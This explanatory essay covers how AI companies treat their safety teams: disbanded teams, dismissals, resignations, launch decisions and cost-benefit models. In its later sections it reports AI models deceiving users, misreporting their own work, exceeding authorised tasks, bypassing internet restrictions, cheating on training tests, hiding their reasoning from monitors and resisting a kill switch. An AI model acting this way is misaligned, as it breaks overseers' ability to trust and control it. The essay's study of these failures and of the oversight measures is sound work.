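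The team lasted ten months. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, just after the release of GPT-4o, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Fortune reported that the team never received what OpenAI had promised.

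The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and excluded anything it acquired later. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fixed amount that began as 20% of the total would be 10% after one year and 2.5% after three.

Leike gave one side of the story, and most research groups want more computing power than they get, but Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Other researchers lost out too. Former Meta employees told CNBC in 2025 that the company had pushed its main AI research laboratory aside in favour of the group building generative AI products, according to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. Executives may have favoured whatever would reach customers soonest, rather than having anything against safety in particular.

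A shortage of computing power leaves little trace, because an experiment that never runs produces no finding for a product team to reject. Superalignment did long-term research and did not review launches, so its complaint was about how OpenAI divided its resources rather than about any one product.

By August 2024 at least eight more safety researchers had left, including co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, told the magazine that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term risks remained. OpenAI had meanwhile created a Safety and Security Committee, which Altman would lead (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Altman left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, a professor on OpenAI's board, became its chair. By April 2025 only two of the five senior employees who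 had started on the committee still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

### Where the work goes when a team closes

Companies that close a safety team nearly always say that the work will continue somewhere else.

| Team | Date | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | The last members, about seven, lost their jobs | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI would do the work |
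| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Most members moved to generative AI products | They would still support responsible AI across the company |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders resigned and the team closed | The work would become part of OpenAI's wider research |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Its leader resigned and other departments absorbed it | OpenAI supported his decision to do policy research elsewhere |
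| OpenAI, Preparedness | By April 2025 | Several teams took over parts of the work | The Safety Advisory Group now handled all governance |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Its members moved to other teams | This was a routine reorganisation |
| xAI, safety staff | February 2026 | Former employees called safety "a dead org" | Safety was everyone's job |

The Microsoft team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to seven, and Microsoft eliminated those jobs the following March, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a vice-president, explained the first cut. He said the pressure from the top to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very, very high". An employee asked him to reconsider, but he declined because the pressure would remain.

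Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules. The closed team had shown designers how to apply those rules, and former members told Platformer that its closure left a gap in that work. The company still does safety work, such as reviewing its generative AI products before release.

The changes came faster at OpenAI. Its AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. When the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left, he said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. The Preparedness team lost two heads in its first 16 months. The first moved to work on AI reasoning, and the second announced that he had become an intern on a healthcare project. OpenAI denies a later report that it disbanded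 the team in July 2026. One former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were hard to find even inside the company, and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

### "Everyone's job is safety"

Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026. Musk said the company had parted with some people in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Former employees gave other reasons, including poor safety standards and the company's failure to catch up with its rivals. Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* reports that one told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety", which he said was better than having a fake, powerless department to calm outsiders.

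There is a serious argument for this position. Ali and colleagues suspected that some ethics teams had so little authority because their role was symbolic. A separate team also gives everyone else an excuse, as with the product manager who trusted that a product must be responsible because so many other teams had to approve it. Engineers who know nobody will check after them may check more carefully. They also see flaws first and can fix them themselves, while safety staff mostly have to persuade someone else to. The product team already does the most time-consuming part of prevention, so a company might as well say so openly and promote people for doing it well.

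Musk's examples support him less than he suggested. He said that Tesla had no safety team and made the safest car, and he made a similar claim about SpaceX. But SpaceX has had a vice-president for build and flight reliability. Regulators also oversee both companies. The Federal Aviation Administration has to license SpaceX's launches, and the American road safety regulator can order Tesla to recall a car, whereas no American agency had to approve Grok's image tools.

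The main objection to giving everyone a shared duty is that no particular person has to say no. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* engineers all notice that the chatbot with a memory stores what users say about their health. If at least one of them objects, the company fixes the problem, and each engineer gains a benefit *b*. Whoever objects has to deal with arguments and an annoyed manager, a burden of *c*. Because *c* is smaller than *b*, an engineer who was alone would object, but each engineer in a group hopes that somebody else will.

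Say that each engineer stays silent with probability *q*. Objecting is worth *b* − *c* for certain. Silence is worth *b* unless all the others are silent too, so on average it is worth *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹). The group settles where the two are equal, which is where

*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c* / *b*

and the chance that nobody objects is *q*ⁿ. If objecting costs half of what the fix is worth, a lone engineer always speaks up. With two engineers there is a 25% chance that neither does, and with ten the chance of complete silence is 46%.

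Real engineers can talk to one another and agree on who will raise the problem, so they stay quiet less often than in the model. The model also leaves out conscience and people who enjoy an argument. But it does explain why it helps to make objecting one person's job. That person can't leave the objection to someone else, and suffers less for objecting because colleagues expect it.

The case for spreading safety work through the product teams is strong for fixing problems but weak for raising objections. A company can put safety specialists in every product team and still keep a central unit with a duty to object, which is roughly what Microsoft does. Companies in heavy industry have long had to choose between centralised and decentralised safety functions. The closures in the table deserve more suspicion when nobody can name who now has the duty to object.

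### Google and Timnit Gebru

The December 2020 dispute between Google and Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, was over a research paper rather than a product launch. Gebru had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender. The paper covered the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from text on the internet. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru said she would remove her name if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave.

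Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and had reached internal reviewers a day before the deadline, though they needed two weeks. Google also objected to an email she had sent colleagues criticising its diversity efforts.

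Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had made some staff question their place at the company. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her own emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. The paper came out the next month and became one of the most cited in its field.

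### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They had been arguing that the company should keep the ability to read its models' reasoning.

Current models write notes to themselves as they work, and staff read these notes to find out why a model misbehaved. OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, sends information back through some of its layers before it writes anything down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that this design seems to make a model smarter for its cost but harder to monitor, and OpenAI's own report on Astra describes "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the change was modest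 and that he shared the worry about where it could lead. In August, Balesni and others had proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that would hide a model's notes from people.

On 1 September the news site The Information published details of Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what followed.

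OpenAI says its investigation found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Signal was not an approved channel, although a spokeswoman said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. A research leader told staff that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and that the company strongly agreed with the three's recommendations. Parts of this are easy to believe. The design of a leading model is very valuable to competitors, and an employer can't check messages that have deleted themselves. Anthropic also forbids its staff to discuss model architectures with METR, the evaluator that examined the Hugging Face break-in.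 A company may also have good legal reasons to say little about people it has fired.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation, so communicating with METR was his job. He says OpenAI objected to how he did it. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed the company's secrets first. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies that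 he was the source of the leak.

Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests (Associated Press, 2026).

Both accounts could be partly true. People who talk to outsiders every day may well break some rule about doing so, and a company that finds them inconvenient may then enforce a rule it usually ignores. Settling this would require knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. If people on product teams also lost their jobs for sending disappearing messages, OpenAI's account would be more convincing. If they kept their jobs, retaliation would look more likely. OpenAI's denial can't settle the question because, as Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it.

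In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Google said it fired Mitchell for mishandling documents. Companies may use rules about handling information as a pretext, but people who believe the public is in danger may also be more willing to break them. Devin Kim's lawsuit alleges that xAI's leaders targeted him because he tried to put guardrails on Grok, according to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). No court has tested that claim yet.

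### Resigning in public

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI later in October and explained why in an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

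Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. One argument for this approach is that no laboratory test can anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of users will do. Sycophancy in ChatGPT was a problem that appeared after release, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. But Robinson argued that a loss of control over a very capable model might not be reversible. He wanted developers to hire safety experts from other fields, such as nuclear power, and to find out how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching before building much more capable ones.

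His evidence included the Hugging Face break-in and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Both incidents were already public, so his essay mainly adds the judgement of someone who had supervised a dozen safety reports and still thought the company was not being careful enough. OpenAI answered that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

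Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Safety staff in the interview studies described the same lack of time.

When the most worried people resign, those who stay are less worried on average, and the next person to object has fewer allies. Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI safety researcher, said when she resigned that the company's culture had changed since several important colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Some who leave take their skills to other AI companies. Former OpenAI employees who thought the company put commercial growth ahead of safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and Leike and Schulman joined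 it in 2024.

Anthropic has since had public resignations too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say exactly why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes. In September Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that spread widely online, and within days the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace. They were also under other pressure to do so, including from METR's report and the employees' petition, so it is hard to say how much effect his resignation had.

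### Do the people who stay keep quiet?

In the volunteer's dilemma, a dismissal matters because it makes people expect to lose more by objecting. Suppose ten engineers could object, and the loss each expects from objecting rises from half the value of the fix to four fifths. The chance that nobody objects then rises from 46% to 78%. If the expected loss exceeds the value of the fix, even a safety officer with a clear duty to object would do better to keep quiet.

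Vague reasons for a dismissal probably frighten more people than clear ones. Employees who know that a colleague lost her job over Signal can stop using it, but if they have heard several explanations, none in writing, they may decide to avoid METR altogether. This would make outside evaluators less useful, because they need employees to tell them where to look. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

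There is little direct evidence that people at OpenAI have gone quiet. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is in a good position to hear this, but his account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute. Mowshowitz noted that current OpenAI staff had not commented publicly on the dismissals, which could reflect fear, ordinary discretion about colleagues or agreement with the company. At xAI, a former employee told The Verge that "you survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants".

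People's actions are better evidence than what they say about their colleagues. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They had some reason to be careful, because until a few weeks earlier OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. By the summer of 2026, however, more than 1,200 employees of leading companies supported the petition for a slower pace. Signing was safer among so many people, and the petition was addressed to the American government and contained no accusation against an employer.

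Some employees kept raising concerns after the dismissals. Less than two months later, on 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on conversations with more than two dozen people who knew about internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees were debating whether the companies should keep their most capable models for internal use only, and even whether they should keep training new ones. They worried that models learn to cheat on the tests used in training and increasingly hide their reasoning. Some feared that executives would put profits first.

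The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) describes this as a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives. Some researchers think they can solve the problems, while others want training to stop. Both companies told Axios that they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a commercial cost. It had already delayed the start of a recent model's training so that it could improve security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

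Fear evidently didn't stop these sources from talking to a reporter anonymously, but an anonymous quotation can't influence a launch the way an objection at a launch review can. Some may have first raised the same concerns with their managers without success, while others may have been too afraid to.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether employees now raise fewer concerns than they did before October. OpenAI could count the concerns staff file each month, but a fall would be hard to interpret because people also file fewer when there are fewer problems or when they no longer expect an answer. Anonymous surveys before and after a dismissal would be more informative. Legal protection for whistleblowers may make objecting less risky, but less so when an employer can point to some other rule the employee broke.

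## When do safety teams win?

On 28 September 2026, three days before it fired the three researchers, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and to Codex, its programming tool, in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, announced the decision and said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised or on telling them what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

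GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It was more deceptive and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools in unsafe ways. Press reports don't name the evaluations or give the scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

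The model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less prone to what Jain called laziness, or giving up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is presumably also more likely to keep trying when the obstacle is a limit its user set.

None of these reports mentions anyone on the product side who wanted to launch the model anyway, so there may have been no dispute for the safety team to win. The product team had its own reasons to wait, since business customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work.

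A bad release would also have hurt OpenAI more than usual that month. The company was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*). OpenAI was also under less pressure to impress investors, because Altman had ruled out a public share sale in 2026. He said it was time to "put safety and mission first" (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*).

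The timing was awkward because Anthropic launched a new model the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the day after. But OpenAI lost fairly little by waiting. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old. At the conference OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which the company's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI also planned to train the cancelled model's base further. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so customers got an upgraded Astra between two and seven weeks later than planned.

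OpenAI's safety standard for releasing a model seems to depend partly on the previous model. In one set of tests, GPT-6.1 Sol tried to get round warnings 23.5% of the time, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. OpenAI released it even though it did worse than GPT-6 Astra (17.4%), but it did far better than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced (64.4%). Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't rule out that this cancelled model was safer than GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI launched a day later. A more capable model should probably have to meet a stricter standard. Still, "no worse than the last one" is a convenient rule for safety staff because they don't need agreement on how much deception is acceptable.

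### The training pause in August

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time, and OpenAI's own pages confirm this. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model practises tasks and is scored on the results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs and tests then continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. That run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

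Safety staff had two strong arguments for the pause, the Hugging Face break-in and the Preparedness Framework. The framework required safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" capability, and on 7 August OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might have reached that level in cyberattacks. The company says the new security work caused "great cost and delays", and estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. It does not say who proposed the pause or whether anyone opposed it.

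OpenAI also changed how it responds when its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. This rule favours stopping when there is doubt, whereas companies usually go ahead with a launch in that situation.

The new system did not work smoothly. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use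 for all its most capable models.

Anthropic also paused some of its training after Claude took unauthorised actions. It told Axios that it needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which its models train (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

### Releasing less of a product

A company can also launch a product to fewer people or with fewer features. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of the work for several weeks, then released the model in early September. At first, it gave only a small group of testers the model's most advanced cyberattack abilities, and it planned to give more defenders access later. It also trained the model to refuse more dangerous requests.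 In tests with prompts designed to get round its rules, the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Anthropic likewise gave its Mythos model first to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

A company that refuses to delay a launch may still accept a restriction on the product. In the earlier example of the chatbot with a memory, the company bears a fifth of the harm, so it refuses to spend $4 million on a delay that saves it only $2 million. Suppose it could launch on time with the memory switched off in conversations about health. This would cost it $1 million of business and cut the chance of a leak by 1.5 percentage points instead of 2, preventing $7.5 million of expected harm. The company's share of that is $1.5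 million, so it would agree. Society would also gain slightly more than from the full delay, $6.5 million after costs instead of $6 million.

Restricting access works best when the danger depends on who uses the product. A criminal and a hospital's security team would use the same cyberattack tool for different purposes. A model that misreports its own work is a problem for every user, which may be why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra instead of restricting access to it.

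The safety case for GPT-6 Astra prevailed only in part. OpenAI released the model even though its design made its reasoning harder to monitor, a problem that had worried the three dismissed researchers. The Preparedness Framework had a threshold for cyberattacks but no comparable one for how well staff can read a model's reasoning.

### Two products withdrawn before ChatGPT

Twitter and Microsoft each withdrew a feature that had been in use for years. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped photos for the feed often seemed to keep white faces and cut out black ones. Twitter's researchers tested it on pairs of faces and found fairly small departures from an even split, 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. They argued that it was also a problem that people had no say in how the software presented them. By May 2021, Twitter's phone apps were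 showing most single photos whole. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the company's machine learning ethics team, concluded that people should decide how to crop a picture. Elon Musk laid off nearly all of the team after he bought Twitter in 2022.

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop selling software designed to infer people's emotions from their faces. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones had a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, said that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are, and that such inferences may not hold across uses, regions and groups of people. Microsoft made the change while bringing its face software into line with the second version of its Responsible AI Standard. It kept the technology for some accessibility tools, such as an app that describes blind people's surroundings to them.

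### Which arguments persuade leaders?

In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) examined what had worked for safety teams, whereas most studies focus on the obstacles. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in industries such as finance, healthcare and entertainment. Ten were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products.

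All 16 said that fear of bad press influenced their companies, and nearly all mentioned the law. Six found it useful to keep a list of other companies' public failures, and one called this the most effective argument. Seven said that publicity about companies that had mistreated or cut their responsible AI teams made other companies want to look different, so a dismissal at one company may help safety staff at its rivals.

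Praise had much less effect. Only one participant gave a notable example, a public ethics award that the company then felt it had to live up to. Generative AI made more people aware of the risks, but one interviewee said it "mostly pushed the innovation impulse", so safety staff gained less momentum than the business.

Safety staff also won by asking for something easy. Some added fairness work to a change engineers were already making, such as a move to new hardware. One offered to reduce compliance paperwork for teams that could show they were taking the issue seriously. Another negotiated "time-boxes", in which a product team agreed to delay its launch by a fixed number of weeks and show that it was working on the problem. Product teams accepted because they knew when the delay would end. But a team's effort is hard to enforce, and if the team tries hard and fails, users still get a harmful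 product.

The same strategy can limit what staff ask for. One interviewee said, "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel", but admitted that this approach never achieves anything radical. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. They also studied how responsible AI became a higher priority at companies in general, so their findings can't show how often any argument wins a dispute over a launch.

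### Testing the conditions against the cases

The interviews and cases suggest six conditions that might help a safety team win.

| Condition | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack abilities | Twitter's cropping | Microsoft's emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set in advance | Unclear | Yes | No | Partly, in a new standard |
| Measurable failure | Yes | Yes | Yes, but small | No, experts disagreed on what to measure |
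| Early involvement | Unclear | Yes, during development | No | No |
| Senior sponsor | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Public attention before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly from researchers and campaigners |
| Cheap alternative | Yes, other recent models | Yes, restricted access | Yes, showing the whole picture | Yes, keeping the rest of the software |

In all four cases, the company had an alternative that wouldn't do much harm to its business. Having one isn't enough by itself. OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 even though it could have left the previous version running. But when stopping would do the business serious harm, the other conditions probably have to be much stronger.

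Public attention came before all four decisions, though mostly after release for GPT-4o, Meta's companions and Grok's image tools. Leaders seem to respond more to a recent embarrassment than to a forecast of one, which fits what Wang and colleagues heard about lists of failures.

Measurement helps safety teams less consistently. Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition partly because nobody could say exactly what it measured, but Meta's safety staff could show that the company's chatbot was breaking its rules and still lost. A measurement is most useful when everyone already agrees that the behaviour being measured is a fault. OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model" and reported that it went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new OpenAI test, so selling a successor that did this more often would have been awkward.

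The best evidence for setting thresholds in advance comes from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattack abilities and restricted them, but it had no threshold for how readable the model's reasoning should be, and it released the model anyway. The difference in effort could explain this equally well, since OpenAI could restrict access to the cyberattack abilities in a few weeks but might have had to redesign the model to make its reasoning easier to read.

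It is hard to tell from these decisions whether a senior sponsor matters, because someone senior had to agree to each of them. A dispute at Meta is better evidence, because safety staff there failed to keep teenagers away from user-created chatbots until they enlisted more senior executives, and then Zuckerberg relented.

The table probably understates the importance of early involvement, because a case never becomes public if a safety team changes the design before anyone outside knows about it. Early involvement is also difficult to arrange. An interviewee in finance told Wang and colleagues that thousands of teams were building models and that 80% of the models never went into use. Safety staff who joined every project at the start would spend most of their time on products that never launched.

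### Why wins are harder to see

Safety teams' wins are harder to see from outside the company than their losses, because a feature the team objects to may never appear. Employees then have no complaint to take to a reporter, and outsiders can't tell whether a model was dropped for safety reasons or because it didn't work. When the team loses, outsiders can examine the product, and sometimes there are also injured users, angry employees and a lawsuit that makes the company release its emails.

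Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. A company that announces that a model failed a safety test admits a fault and tells rivals about its future products. One person interviewed by Wang and colleagues said their company did responsible AI work but was too afraid of criticism to talk about it, or even to make visible changes.

A company may publicise a win when it needs to look careful, as OpenAI did in September. The public record therefore probably leaves out many small wins and includes some decisions companies would have made for commercial reasons anyway. Twitter's and Microsoft's withdrawals became public because customers were already using the features. If OpenAI's testers had found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra a few months earlier, the company could have retrained the model before planning a launch, and the public would not have heard about it.

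## Is the product side sometimes right?

A manager who overrules a safety team may accept that the risk is real but think waiting is worse, because users go without a useful product until it is released. Even people who favour caution feel this loss. When OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI researcher Nick Cammarata thought the company had acted responsibly. But he was sad about "the tinkerers who could have built wonderful new applications", Eric Zelikman reported in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*.

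The earlier example of a $4 million delay left out the loss to people who could have used the product sooner. Suppose a company spends an extra month testing a tool that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Releasing the tool later doesn't help patients who took such a combination during that month.

However, the people who benefit from a product are often not the people it harms. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives the example of fully automated copywriting, which may help its users but make online information worse for everyone. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". Applied strictly, his rule might also block the tool for doctors, since much of the evidence that it helps patients would come from using it.

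### Blame for harms but not for delays

A product manager with a launch bonus will object too rarely, but safety staff have skewed incentives too. People will ask why they approved a product that hurt someone, but if they block a harmless one, nobody finds out that it was harmless, and users seldom complain about a product they have never seen. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will therefore object too often.

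*What Should Be Done*, a 2026 essay about government review of AI models, predicts an extreme case in which officials refuse every company request to release a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos until they have a standard for what counts as safe.

Most safety staff in companies can't block a launch, and those in the interview studies often asked for less than they wanted. When a team that relies on goodwill raises false alarms, product managers stop listening to it. Excessive caution is more likely in a team with the authority to stop a launch. A clear standard would help there too, because a reviewer who had followed it could approve a launch without taking all the blame if something went wrong.

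### Usually wrong and still worth heeding

Suppose a company plans 100 launches, and 5 of them would do serious harm. Its safety team objects to 4 of those 5, but also to 19 of the 95 harmless ones, so only 4 of its 23 warnings are right. A manager who overrules all 23 will be right 19 times, and will probably conclude that the team is alarmist.

But if each delay costs $4 million and each harmful launch does $50 million of damage, heeding all 23 warnings costs $92 million and prevents $200 million of harm. An average warning prevents $8.7 million of harm, more than twice the cost of a delay. In general, heeding the warnings is worthwhile when

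share of warnings that are right × size of harm > cost of a delay

With these figures, the team has to be right only 8% of the time, and it is right 17% of the time. The answer changes if delays cost more or the team is less accurate.

| Case | Warnings | Cost of delays | Harm prevented | Net gain from heeding every warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 23 | $92m | $200m | $108m |
| Users also lose $5m from each delay | 23 | $207m | $200m | −$7m |
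| The team catches only 2 of the 5 harmful launches | 21 | $84m | $100m | $16m |
| The team catches only 1 of the 5, no better than chance | 20 | $80m | $50m | −$30m |
| The team objects to 50 harmless launches instead of 19 | 54 | $216m | $200m | −$16m |

So the product side can be right to ignore a team even when some of its warnings are correct. In this example, the $5 million loss to users per delay is enough to reverse the answer. The example also assumes that a delay always fixes the problem. If it worked only half the time, heeding the team would prevent $100 million of harm at a cost of $92 million, which is barely worthwhile.

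A company can test each of the 23 warnings before deciding which launches to delay. Suppose a further test costs $500,000 per launch, clears 15 of the 19 false alarms and still catches all 4 harmful launches. Testing all 23 costs $11.5 million, and delaying the remaining 8 costs $32 million. The company prevents the same $200 million of harm for less than half the cost of delaying all 23. A product team that doubts a warning does more good by demanding a test like this than by overruling the warning.

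The calculation becomes less useful when the possible harm is enormous. If a harmful launch would do $5 billion of damage, the safety team would need to be right only once in 1,250 warnings for its delays to be worthwhile. Almost any objection would then justify a delay if someone could imagine a large enough disaster. Product teams can fairly ask for evidence that such a disaster is possible, but they can't fairly insist on waiting until one has happened.

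### Learning from use

OpenAI defends iterative deployment, the release-and-fix approach that David Robinson criticised when he resigned. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argued that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because AI improves through a series of steps, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one. It also argued that releasing each step gives society time to adapt.

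When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it worried particularly about political disinformation. It then caught hundreds of people and groups misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers, because people running earlier disinformation campaigns had written long texts. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. More testing before the launch probably wouldn't have corrected these mistakes. But OpenAI started with a small group of users, so this is evidence for releasing a product gradually, not for launching it to everyone at once.

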